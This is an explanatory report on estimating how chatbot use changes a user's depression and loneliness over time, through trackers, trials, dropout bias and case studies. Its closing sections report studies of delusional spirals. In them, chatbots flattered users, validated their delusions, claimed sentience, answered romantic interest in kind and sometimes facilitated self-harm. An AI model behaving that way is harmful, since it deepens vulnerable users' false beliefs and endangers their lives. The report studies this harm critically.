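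### How realistic the simulated clients are

LongCounsel-8 combines real materials from different people, so a simulated client may have one person's life story, another's depression scores and a third's mix of symptoms. In a real person, these are related. Hanna's score rises because of her separation, and she talks about the separation, so a tracker could use the event as well as her symptoms to estimate the change. In the simulation, the events in a client's profile may be unrelated to the changes in their scores, which could make tracking harder than it would be with real people.

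In other ways the test is probably too easy. A counsellor spends all 20 exchanges on the client's problems, whereas Hanna may spend a whole week asking about recipes. Every client attends all five sessions, and none drops out because they feel too ill. The scores in the original data are also months apart, but the models' instructions give only the order of the sessions, whereas a real client would talk about what had happened since the last one.

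The dialogues are fairly realistic, but a language model could still tell short extracts of them from real counselling 69–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 83% for two older simulated datasets. The methods also learned from the simulated clients' own questionnaire answers, which are unreliable for severe depression. In the main dataset, clients with a preset score of 15 or more overstated that score by 3.4 points on average. Li and colleagues warn that methods may inherit this bias, and they don't consider the benchmark a basis for monitoring real people.

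I expect the ranking of methods and the exact error figures to change on real conversations. The finding that accurate individual scores don't guarantee accurate trends is more likely to hold, because it follows from the arithmetic as well as the simulation.

### Changes in real people's posts

Researchers who study social media can follow what real people write over time, but they don't have those people's questionnaire scores. In *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text*, Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues (2022) defined the task of finding "moments of change" in a person's posts. These are either switches, which are sudden shifts in mood, or escalations, which are gradual progressions. Hanna's decline over the first three months would be an escalation, but it would have been a switch if one phone call had taken her from cheerful to hopeless. The researchers had people label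 such moments in 500 timelines containing 18,700 posts.

The task has since become a recurring competition at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. For the 2026 edition, the organisers provided Reddit timelines from 30 users for training and 10 for testing. *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came fourth at finding moments of change. The team used several open language models to rate the helpful and harmful states of mind in each post, then used simpler classifiers to identify changes across neighbouring posts.

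The entry scored 0.572 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real changes a system finds with the share of its detections that are correct (1 is perfect). A model that the organisers had trained on timelines got the same score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model given instructions but no examples, scored 0.272. Training on timelines therefore seems to help a good deal, but the exact figures are uncertain because the test had only ten users.

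Escalations were easier to find than switches, but part of the reason may not apply to a chatbot. The escalation classifier also used posts written after the one it was classifying, and adding them was one of the changes that improved its results. A tracker meant to detect Hanna's decline during the second month would not yet have her messages from the third.

In the same competition, Ziaei Bideh and colleagues had a model describe how a person's state developed over a series of posts. When the model first summarised each post and then worked from those summaries, its descriptions agreed less with the experts' (0.722 instead of 0.797 on a measure of consistency) and contradicted them more. The researchers think the summaries lost details needed to see the change. A tracker that compares Hanna's monthly summaries could have the same problem.

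In all this work, the correct answer is what human readers concluded from the posts, so it depends on what the users chose to disclose. *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023) points out that the users in such datasets may disclose more than most people do.

Privacy is one reason there is little evidence on leading models. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues used only open models on their own servers, because sending the posts to a commercial model could have compromised confidentiality.

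### Real chats and repeated questionnaires

The most direct test of a tracker would use real chats from people who also filled in a depression questionnaire several times. No study from 2026 seems to have run this test, although several have some of the necessary data.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to Hanna's situation, because its participants used a general-purpose chatbot. The 766 participants contributed 187,093 conversations, and each completed the PHQ-8 once. Those who scored 10 or more had larger shares of conversations about mental health (5.7% vs. 3.1%) and of conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% vs. 9.7%) than those who scored lower. They also had more months in which mental health made up over 5% of their use.

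These differences were too small to identify individuals. The best model based on language had an AUC of 0.591, only slightly better than random guessing (0.5). Of the people it flagged, 34% scored 10 or more, compared with 25% of all participants. The Ash model's AUC was 0.88, but it was a much larger model, and its users had come to talk about their mental health. Sehgal and colleagues used mostly word counts, so a stronger model might make more accurate predictions from the same histories.

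A difference between people also need not hold within one person. Depressed users may write at night more often than others, but if Hanna starts writing at night, she may have changed shifts at work. Sehgal and colleagues list shift work, caring for others, insomnia and loneliness as possible explanations for late-night chats. They had only one questionnaire per person, so they could not check whether a user's late-night chats increase when that user gets worse, and they state that they did not measure change in symptoms.

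The other studies also leave this question open:

- *MEM-STRESS* (2026) followed people who used a stress-management chatbot over several sessions. Its language analysis pooled each person's sessions and compared groups, not change over time.
- *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 439 people twice. It tested whether their earlier use of chatbots predicted their later well-being, which is a different task from estimating their trend from conversations.
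- Tieleman and colleagues had only one questionnaire for each Ash user. They note that a five-point change is close to their model's average error, and that the model still needs testing on changes within users.

The MIT Media Lab's four-week trial collected both chats and repeated questionnaires, but it was designed to compare ways of using ChatGPT. A company with consenting users could run the missing study fairly easily. It would ask a few hundred people to complete the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, every month, estimate changes in their scores from the chats alone, and check whether those estimates were more accurate than assuming no change.

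### Better ways to estimate change

One remedy is to train a model to predict the change directly from a pair of conversations, rather than scoring each one separately and subtracting. The model can then learn which signs of change matter, such as Hanna mentioning her friends again, and ignore habits of speech that stay the same. Li and colleagues recommend this approach for future methods. *CLPsych 2022* (2022), the list of papers from that year's workshop, includes a precedent from the work on social media that used "difference embeddings". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and subtracting one embedding from another gives a model a representation of how the two texts differ.

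Estimating change directly won't automatically prevent flattening. If developers train a model only to minimise its average error, it will again learn to predict small changes, because most changes are small. They would also have to reward the model for correctly predicting the direction of large changes, and test it separately on improvements and declines.

A simpler version needs no training. A language model reads two of Hanna's conversations without dates and judges which one she seems worse in. If the model tends to overrate everyone's depression, it would overrate hers in both conversations, and the error should largely cancel. Since Lin found that the order of the answer options can affect a model's judgment, the software should ask twice, with the conversations in opposite order, and count a result only if the answers agree. Comparing every pair of five months gives ten judgments,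 and contradictions among them would show how unreliable they are. The conversations should also be of a similar kind, or the model may only be comparing topics, such as the separation and dinner.

Some researchers have asked about change in this way, but without a good check on the answers. *Combining Hierachical VAEs with LLMs for clinically meaningful timeline summarisation* (2024) prompted a model to say whether a person's mood and functioning stay consistent or fluctuate, and which events go with any changes. The prompt lets the model answer "None", because a model that must always describe a change will report one even when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues also mention TheraPhase, a dataset for predicting whether symptoms improve between the beginning and end of counselling. Its reference answers come from a language model, so it can't show whether such judgments match how clients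 actually fared.

Averaging over more conversations also reduces error. *Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate how likely each post is to show no, moderate or severe depression. It converts these probabilities into a score from 0 to 2, averages the scores for each day, and searches the series for points where the level shifts. If Hanna writes on ten days in each of two months, and each day's estimate has an independent error of 3.3 points, the error in the difference between the monthly averages is 1.5 points. Subtracting the averages also cancels any error that stays the same throughout both months, but not one that lasts for weeks and then changes, for example because Hanna wrote about her separation all through March and about a new job in May.

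The most dependable remedy is probably to ask Hanna the same question once a month, such as how often she has felt down over the past two weeks. Her earlier answers would also help predict whether she will get worse. Wu and colleagues cite a year-long study in which people's previous PHQ-9 scores were the most important predictors of later deterioration.

This is difficult because people stop answering. Tieleman and colleagues cite a review of eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, half of whom had dropped out after 5.5 days. In another study, people whose depression did not improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better. This produces the same kind of bias the NHS found in its older data.

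Questions and chats can therefore complement each other. Even one completed PHQ-9 would show that tracker A scores Hanna three points too low. Adding three points to all its estimates would give the right month for both times she crossed the cutoff, as long as she keeps playing down her symptoms to the same degree. A second PHQ-9 a few months later would show whether she does.

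## Whether the chatbot caused the change

Even a perfect record of Hanna's scores doesn't show whether the chatbot had anything to do with her decline or her recovery. Its effect on her in any month is the difference between two scores:

effect = her score with the chatbot − her score without it

The second score is counterfactual, so nobody can observe it. In the third month, the effect was −4 if Hanna would otherwise have had nobody to talk to at night, and +4 if she would have called her sister. To estimate the effect, researchers need a substitute for the missing score. Hanna's own earlier score is a poor substitute, though it is the easiest to find.

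### Regression to the mean

People often turn to a chatbot for support when they feel unusually bad. An unusually bad score tends to be followed by a better one, whether or not the person gets help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A score of 13 on a depression questionnaire partly reflects how depressed someone generally is and partly what went wrong in the two weeks it covers, and the effect of those two weeks will probably be smaller next time.

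If the average and the spread of scores stay the same in the population, the expected later score is:

expected later score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

Suppose the mean score is 6 and scores on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.6. Someone who starts at 13 is 7 points above the mean. We should expect her to be 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points above it next time, at 10.2, which is an improvement of 2.8 points without any help.

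Hanna's score fell by 4 points from the third month to the fifth, and regression to the mean could account for 2.8 of those points. The remaining 1.2 points are well within ordinary variation. If the SD of scores is 6, the later scores of people who start at 13 will average 10.2, with an SD of 4.8.

A company that offered a chatbot that had no effect to people who scored 13 could therefore report that their symptoms had fallen by 22%. The same chatbot would appear to harm people who started with few symptoms, since someone who first scores 2 is expected to score 3.6 later.

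The formula also requires choosing a population. If Hanna belongs with people going through a separation, and their mean is 10, her expected later score is 11.8, so her actual score of 9 looks slightly better by comparison. Her chats don't determine which population is right. She might also have recovered for ordinary reasons, such as getting used to living alone. That improvement would be real, but the chatbot would not have caused it.

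Before-and-after figures don't separate the chatbot's effect from other causes of change. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. This figure compares their symptoms with those they had at the start, so it includes any improvement they would have had without Therabot. The trial also had a control group, and the comparison with that group is much better evidence of Therabot's effect.

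### How dropout distorts the average

A provider that surveys its users twice gets second answers only from those who are still there. Suppose 100 users start at 13, after which 60 improve to 9 and 40 get worse, to 15. The average change depends on who answers the second survey:

| Who answers the second survey | People | Average score | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 11.4 | −1.6 |
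| All who improved, half of those who got worse | 80 | 10.5 | −2.5 |
| Half of those who improved, all who got worse | 70 | 12.4 | −0.6 |

The NHS's older data made treatment look too good, as in the second row. Chatbot data may also make the chatbot look worse than it is, because people who feel better may stop using it. A provider can't assume that the two kinds of dropout cancel out.

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI. Only 439 of them answered the second survey about a year later, and the makeup of the sample changed. People who had higher well-being at first, or used chatbots more intensively, were less likely to return. Single people made up 41% of the original sample but 52% of those who came back. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment website. The researchers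 adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from unmeasured differences.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Loneliness, like depression, may lead people to use chatbots rather than result from using them (reverse causation). Surveying the same people repeatedly can help test this, because a person's loneliness in June can't have caused her chatbot use in February.

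For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) reports that 2,149 people returned at least one survey and 979 completed all four. It also reports that in each survey, 26–30% of participants said they used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

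People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated in the following survey. This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other.

On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, which depends on a single question about isolation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the link from chatbot use to later loneliness the more surprising finding. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

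The order of events also can't rule out a third cause that affects chatbot use quickly and loneliness slowly. Hanna's separation might send her to the chatbot within days, while the friends she shared with her partner drift away over several months. The chatbot use would come first even if it did no harm. Folk and Dunn partly addressed this by asking about major life events. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, which counts against breakups as the third cause. A growing conflict at work or a new illness could still increase chatbot use first and loneliness later, and neither is among the events Hedrih lists.

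The Character.AI study also lasted about a year, but it is weaker evidence about whether chatbot use affected well-being or the reverse. Intensity of chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being at the end, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use. They instead found an indirect link, in which heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the end was associated with lower well-being at that point. But they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so becoming depressed during the year might have led some people to use the chatbot more.

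The same problem affects the study's explanation that chatbots displace human company. The researchers measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so the data can't show whether people saw less of their friends because they were chatting, or chatted more because they saw less of their friends, for example after those friends moved away. The estimated indirect effects were also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 SD of well-being for each SD of chatbot use.

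Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that the same laboratory found lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The causation could also run in either direction here, because someone with few friends and low well-being has more reason than most to confide in a chatbot.

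### Chosen use and assigned use

Random assignment removes reverse causation, but only for what the researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week MIT Media Lab trial with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned conditions such as text or voice and personal or impersonal subjects, and the revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions. The earlier summary linked personal conversations to more loneliness and less dependence, but that finding is best treated as unproven.

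Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did have worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people who were having a lonely month may have had more time to chat. The trial therefore gives experimental evidence on voice and subject matter, but only correlational evidence on the amount of use. The null result also doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because the trial had no group without it.

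### Trials against no chatbot

The clearest benefits come from trials whose control group gets no chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the trial behind Dartmouth's figure. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, an anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. Participants with access received daily prompts to use it for four weeks, then kept it for another four without prompts.

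Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because people in both groups signed up while they were unwell. But the people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing yet, so some of the difference may come from hope, attention or a daily routine. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active alternative.

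The participants also had more protection than Hanna does. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot with human supervision can help people with a diagnosis, at least over two months, but it is much weaker evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses alone.

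*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Hanna's situation. The researchers told 60 people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes each time. Another 44 used ChatMind, an app that offers a structured form of therapy, and 43 used neither. After three weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.5 points more in the ChatGPT group, and 2.7 points more in the ChatMind group, than in the group without a chatbot. The two chatbot groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

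This is encouraging but weak evidence. Both reductions are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest clinically important difference. For ChatGPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.6 points, so the true effect could be trivial or substantial. The trial found no significant differences in anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey, and those who were more positive about AI at the start were more likely to complete it.

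The third trial tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing a journal or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app did slightly better on positive emotion, resilience, loneliness and sense of belonging. The difference in positive emotion at the end was 0.33 standard deviations. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

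The student trial also shows why a control group is necessary. Loneliness fell among students with the app, but it also fell among those without it, perhaps because everyone was making friends during the term. Anyone tracking only the app's users would have credited the app with the whole decline. They would also have missed its effect on mindfulness, which stayed about the same among students with the app but fell among those without it.

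Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. Even if the benefits are real, they may come more from the activities with other people than from talking to the chatbot.

### Trials against another activity

The benefits are harder to find when the control group does something comparable. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

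The analysis covered the 155 people who completed the study, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size would usually detect an effect of 0.45 SD but would often miss one of 0.2 SD. The result is therefore some evidence against a large short-term effect on loneliness in either direction, but it does not rule out a small one.

People's own explanations were also an unreliable measure of change. Replika users who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike said it had been better for their relationships, but their scores on the social health questionnaire showed no corresponding difference. If Hanna tells the chatbot that it has improved her friendships, a tracker should treat that as her opinion, not as a measurement of her friendships.

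*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of conversation with GPT-4o. Its 2,302 British participants each talked to the model for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed even high-stakes advice.

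Well-being was slightly lower right after the conversations about problems than after the ones about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (estimated effect −0.02 on the study's well-being scale, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People were willing to act on the advice, but on average it improved their well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did.

In the trial, participants who followed advice about their problems gained more in well-being than those who didn't. The control group showed the same pattern with advice about hobbies, so this difference isn't enough to conclude that the advice about problems worked. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later.

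The apparent harms have a similar explanation. In each group, about 6–8% of participants got clinically worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same whether people had talked about personal problems or hobbies, so discussing problems doesn't seem to have caused the decline. At that rate, 60,000 to 80,000 of every million users would get worse within three weeks of talking to a chatbot about a personal problem, and many of their transcripts might contain what looks like a reason.

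As in the MIT trial, every participant used a chatbot, so this trial can't rule out an effect that both kinds of conversation share. Participants had only one conversation, and a filter blocked potentially harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues warn against applying the results to vulnerable people who use a chatbot for a long time.

Chatbots probably look better when compared with waiting lists than with word games or hobby chats, but these trials also differed in whom they recruited. Therabot's participants had a diagnosis or a high risk of one, while the other two trials recruited mostly from the general population, where many people have few symptoms to improve. A trial that gave depressed people either a chatbot or an equally engaging activity would help separate these explanations.

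### Liking and wanting

Someone may keep returning to a chatbot that she no longer enjoys very much. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the motivation to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it much, most severely in addiction. If this happens with chatbots, a user's return is poor evidence that she enjoys the conversations or benefits from them.

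*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trial with 2,028 British adults. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked for 5–10 minutes with versions of Llama-3.1-70B that the researchers had made more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version was warm, talked about its supposed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking was cold and formal.

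The researchers varied the strength of the behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they multiplied by a larger or smaller amount and added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without memory of their earlier chats. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later.

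On a 100-point scale, participants initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had grown a little tired of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others.

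People with relationship-seeking models, however, became more attached. They reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, by 6 points on average, and the gap widened over the month. Much of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. People with relationship-seeking models were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, though they felt less understood by the model as the four weeks went on. Attachment was highest with moderately warm models, rather than the warmest ones.

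The behavioural evidence is less clear. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model, even though it took extra time. Users of relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to do so overall. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

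Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less over the month, which they describe as a sign of dependency formation. This share is not alarming on its own, because about a quarter of people would fit that description if both trends were random noise. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

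None of this made a detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking models was 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. If the same interval applied to the PHQ-9 and its SD was 6 points, the average effect would be at most about 0.3 points in either direction. There was no significant effect on social health either. Participants felt slightly better right after talking to the warmer models, but this benefit also faded.

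The subject of conversation had a small effect. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm or just failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the model only once. Those who discussed politics had better emotional health than that group, while those who discussed emotions had about the same. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help, though the comparison is not randomised and a daily routine may have helped people regardless of the chatbot.

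The result shows that outcome measures a company might treat as interchangeable can rate the same models differently. A tracker based on first impressions would favour the warm models, and one based on attachment would favour them even more as the weeks went by. A tracker based on emotional health would rate the warm and cold models equally. Of the three measures, first impressions are closest to the short-term ratings that companies often use in training.

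The trial is reassuring about average harm over four weeks, but it can't show what happens after five months. Its conversations were also short, scheduled and supervised, so it can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours in the middle of the night.

### What a tracker can't learn from one user

Even a tracker that read every message could only guess at the chatbot's effect on Hanna, though a more capable model might guess better. If Hanna writes that she cancelled dinner with a friend to keep chatting, for example, that is some evidence that the chatbot is replacing human company. But she might have cancelled anyway, and her record alone can't show how often she would have done so without the chatbot.

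To get more information, the provider could, with Hanna's consent, randomly assign her one of two versions of the chatbot each month and compare her scores. Suppose one version is truly better by 2 points, and her monthly scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 35 months with each version, or nearly six years in total.

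Daily mood would give an answer sooner, because it can be measured every day instead of every month. But this method works only if the effect of one version wears off before the next begins. If Hanna lost touch with her friends while using the first version, switching to the second would not bring them back. So the slow effects that matter most to her are the hardest to measure this way.

Randomizing between users is much more practical. A company that releases a new model in stages could choose at random who gets it first, then ask both groups to complete the PHQ-9 several months later. To detect an average difference of half a point, with an SD of 6, it would need answers from about 2,260 people per group. If it also had their starting scores, and these correlated at 0.6 with the later ones, about 1,450 per group would be enough. Most of the trials above were smaller, but a company with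 a billion users could easily run a larger one.

Detecting rarer harms requires more people. If 7% of users get reliably worse with the old model and 8% with the new one, the company would need about 11,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. One extra case per hundred users would still be serious for a popular product. The company would also have to follow up with people who stopped using the chatbot, because dropout could otherwise undo the benefit of random assignment.

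The same approach could help answer whether heavy use is harmful, which the MIT trial left open. A company could randomly show half its users a reminder to take a break, which would be easier than making people chat for a fixed number of hours. Suppose the reminder reduced average use by two hours a month and average PHQ-9 scores by 0.2 points. Each extra hour of use a month would then add about 0.1 points, as long as the reminder affected scores only by reducing use. That estimate would apply to people who used the chatbot less because of the reminder, and the heaviest users might well ignore it.

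Trackers that read chats could supplement the questionnaires, even if they are unreliable for individuals. Random errors average out in large groups, and a bias that is the same in both groups cancels when they are compared. But the bias may differ between the groups if the two models lead people to write differently. For example, equally depressed users might write more grateful messages to a warmer model, and the tracker would wrongly score them as healthier. To check for this, the company would need questionnaires from some people in each group.

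Such trials would still give only averages. A trial could show that a new model caused an extra ten people in every thousand to get worse, but not which ten, because others in the same group would have got worse anyway. The company could get closer to an answer for Hanna by estimating the effect among people like her, such as those who live alone and have recently separated, but that takes far more data. Detecting a difference in the effect between two halves of the users takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect, even when the difference is as large as that average.

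## How harm develops over long use

The trials described so far found average effects that were small or close to zero. Journalists and doctors have also reported cases of people who lost touch with reality, or died by suicide, after months of talking to a chatbot. These reports can be consistent with the trial results, because a severe but rare harm barely changes an average.

### Why averages can hide severe harm

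Suppose a chatbot raises the PHQ-9 depression score of one user in 1,000 by 12 points, say from 8 (mild) to 20 (severe), and has no effect on anyone else. If a billion people used it, it would make a million of them severely depressed, but the average score would rise by only 0.012 points. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues could only rule out average effects larger than about 0.3 points, 25 times as much.

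Counting the people who get worse doesn't solve the problem. If 70 people in every 1,000 get worse anyway, roughly the rate in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, this chatbot would raise the number to 71.

A trial may also miss the people a chatbot would harm. If the chatbot would harm 1 in 1,000 users, a trial of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. And if researchers see no cases among 1,000 people, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, or three million people in a billion. Researchers have therefore also started with people who came to harm and read their conversations with the chatbot.

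### A proposed feedback loop

One theory is that the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compare this to *folie à deux*, a condition in which a vulnerable person's false belief grows through contact with someone else. The same might happen with a low mood. Here is how the process could look for Hanna, and how good the evidence is for each step:

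| Step | Hanna's version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable user brings a belief or mood | She writes that her friends seem tired of her | Well documented in real chats |
| The model validates it | It replies that they sound unsupportive | Well documented, but much rarer in some newer models |
| The user returns with a stronger version | A week later, she writes that they never liked her | Suggestive, from the order of messages in real chats |
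| The user consults other people less | She stops calling her friends | Mostly conjecture |
| The chat history makes agreement likelier | The model now treats her friends' dislike as a fact | Experiments on models, with large differences between them |

The evidence that users consult other people less is weak because chat logs don't record whom else someone talks to, and the Character.AI study couldn't show whether chatbot use or reduced contact with people came first. A June 2026 paper by Ibrahim and colleagues reports that sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel more tiring and less rewarding over time. That would make people more likely to withdraw, but the finding is about how contact feels, and people may keep seeing friends they find tiring.

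### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the real chatbot conversations of 19 people. In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies seem to reinforce each other over a series of exchanges. Some participants answered a survey for people harmed by chatbots. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support community for such people, or through journalists who had covered their cases. Relatives supplied some of the logs. One participant had died by suicide, and others had spent weeks deluded, which seriously damaged their careers and relationships.

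The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain. The codes cover things users do, such as expressing a delusion, romantic interest or suicidal thoughts, and things the chatbot does, such as claiming to have feelings or discouraging self-harm. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled every message. Its labels matched the majority judgment of human readers on 77.9% of the codes they checked. Labels for rare and serious messages needed more care, so two researchers reviewed every message the model had labelled as containing violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 82 of 133 labels for violent thoughts and 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts.

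Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. They often restated an idea in more impressive terms, then told the user it was exceptional. They claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

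After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also talk for longer and steer the chatbot towards romance. A company that judged its product by engagement would count these conversations as successes.

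The study can't show how common delusional spirals are, because everyone in it had reported harm and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The sample also probably underrepresents people who are still convinced of their delusions, since they are unlikely to volunteer for a study of chatbot harm.

The study also had no comparison group. If GPT-4o flattered all its users in 70% of its messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm and others didn't. To make that comparison, researchers would need chats from a random sample of users and information on how those users fared.

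### Whether the user or the chatbot sustains a delusion

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to estimate who was influencing whom. Their statistical model assumes that each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this effect fades as the conversation continues. It estimates how strongly, and for how long, the user influences the chatbot, the chatbot influences the user, and each influences their own later messages.

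The model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. A user's delusional message had an immediate effect on the chatbot more than four times as strong as the chatbot's effect on the user. But the user's influence faded faster, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence was stronger.

The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's messages also raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly 50%. A user may introduce a delusion in one message, and the chatbot may then keep it going for many more by staying consistent with its earlier replies.

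As with loneliness and chatbot use, the order of events can't rule out a third cause, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A user who was becoming manic over several sleepless nights would write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot said, and the statistical model doesn't include her sleep, medication or life outside the chat. The labels also record only what she wrote, which may not show how firmly she believed it. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would show whether the chatbot was the cause, but it would be unethical.

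The method could still be useful to a provider because it needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, not the text. Mehta and colleagues suggest using it to study groups of users while exposing less of their private conversations, but they consider it unsuitable for diagnosing or screening individuals.

### Whether a long history makes models less safe

Researchers can safely experiment on the model's side of the loop. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions, then used newer models to generate new replies to the users' messages. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 86.2% for the original replies.

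That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had chosen passages in which the original replies were harmful. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a better measure of the improvement, which is still large. But newer and larger models were not better on every measure.

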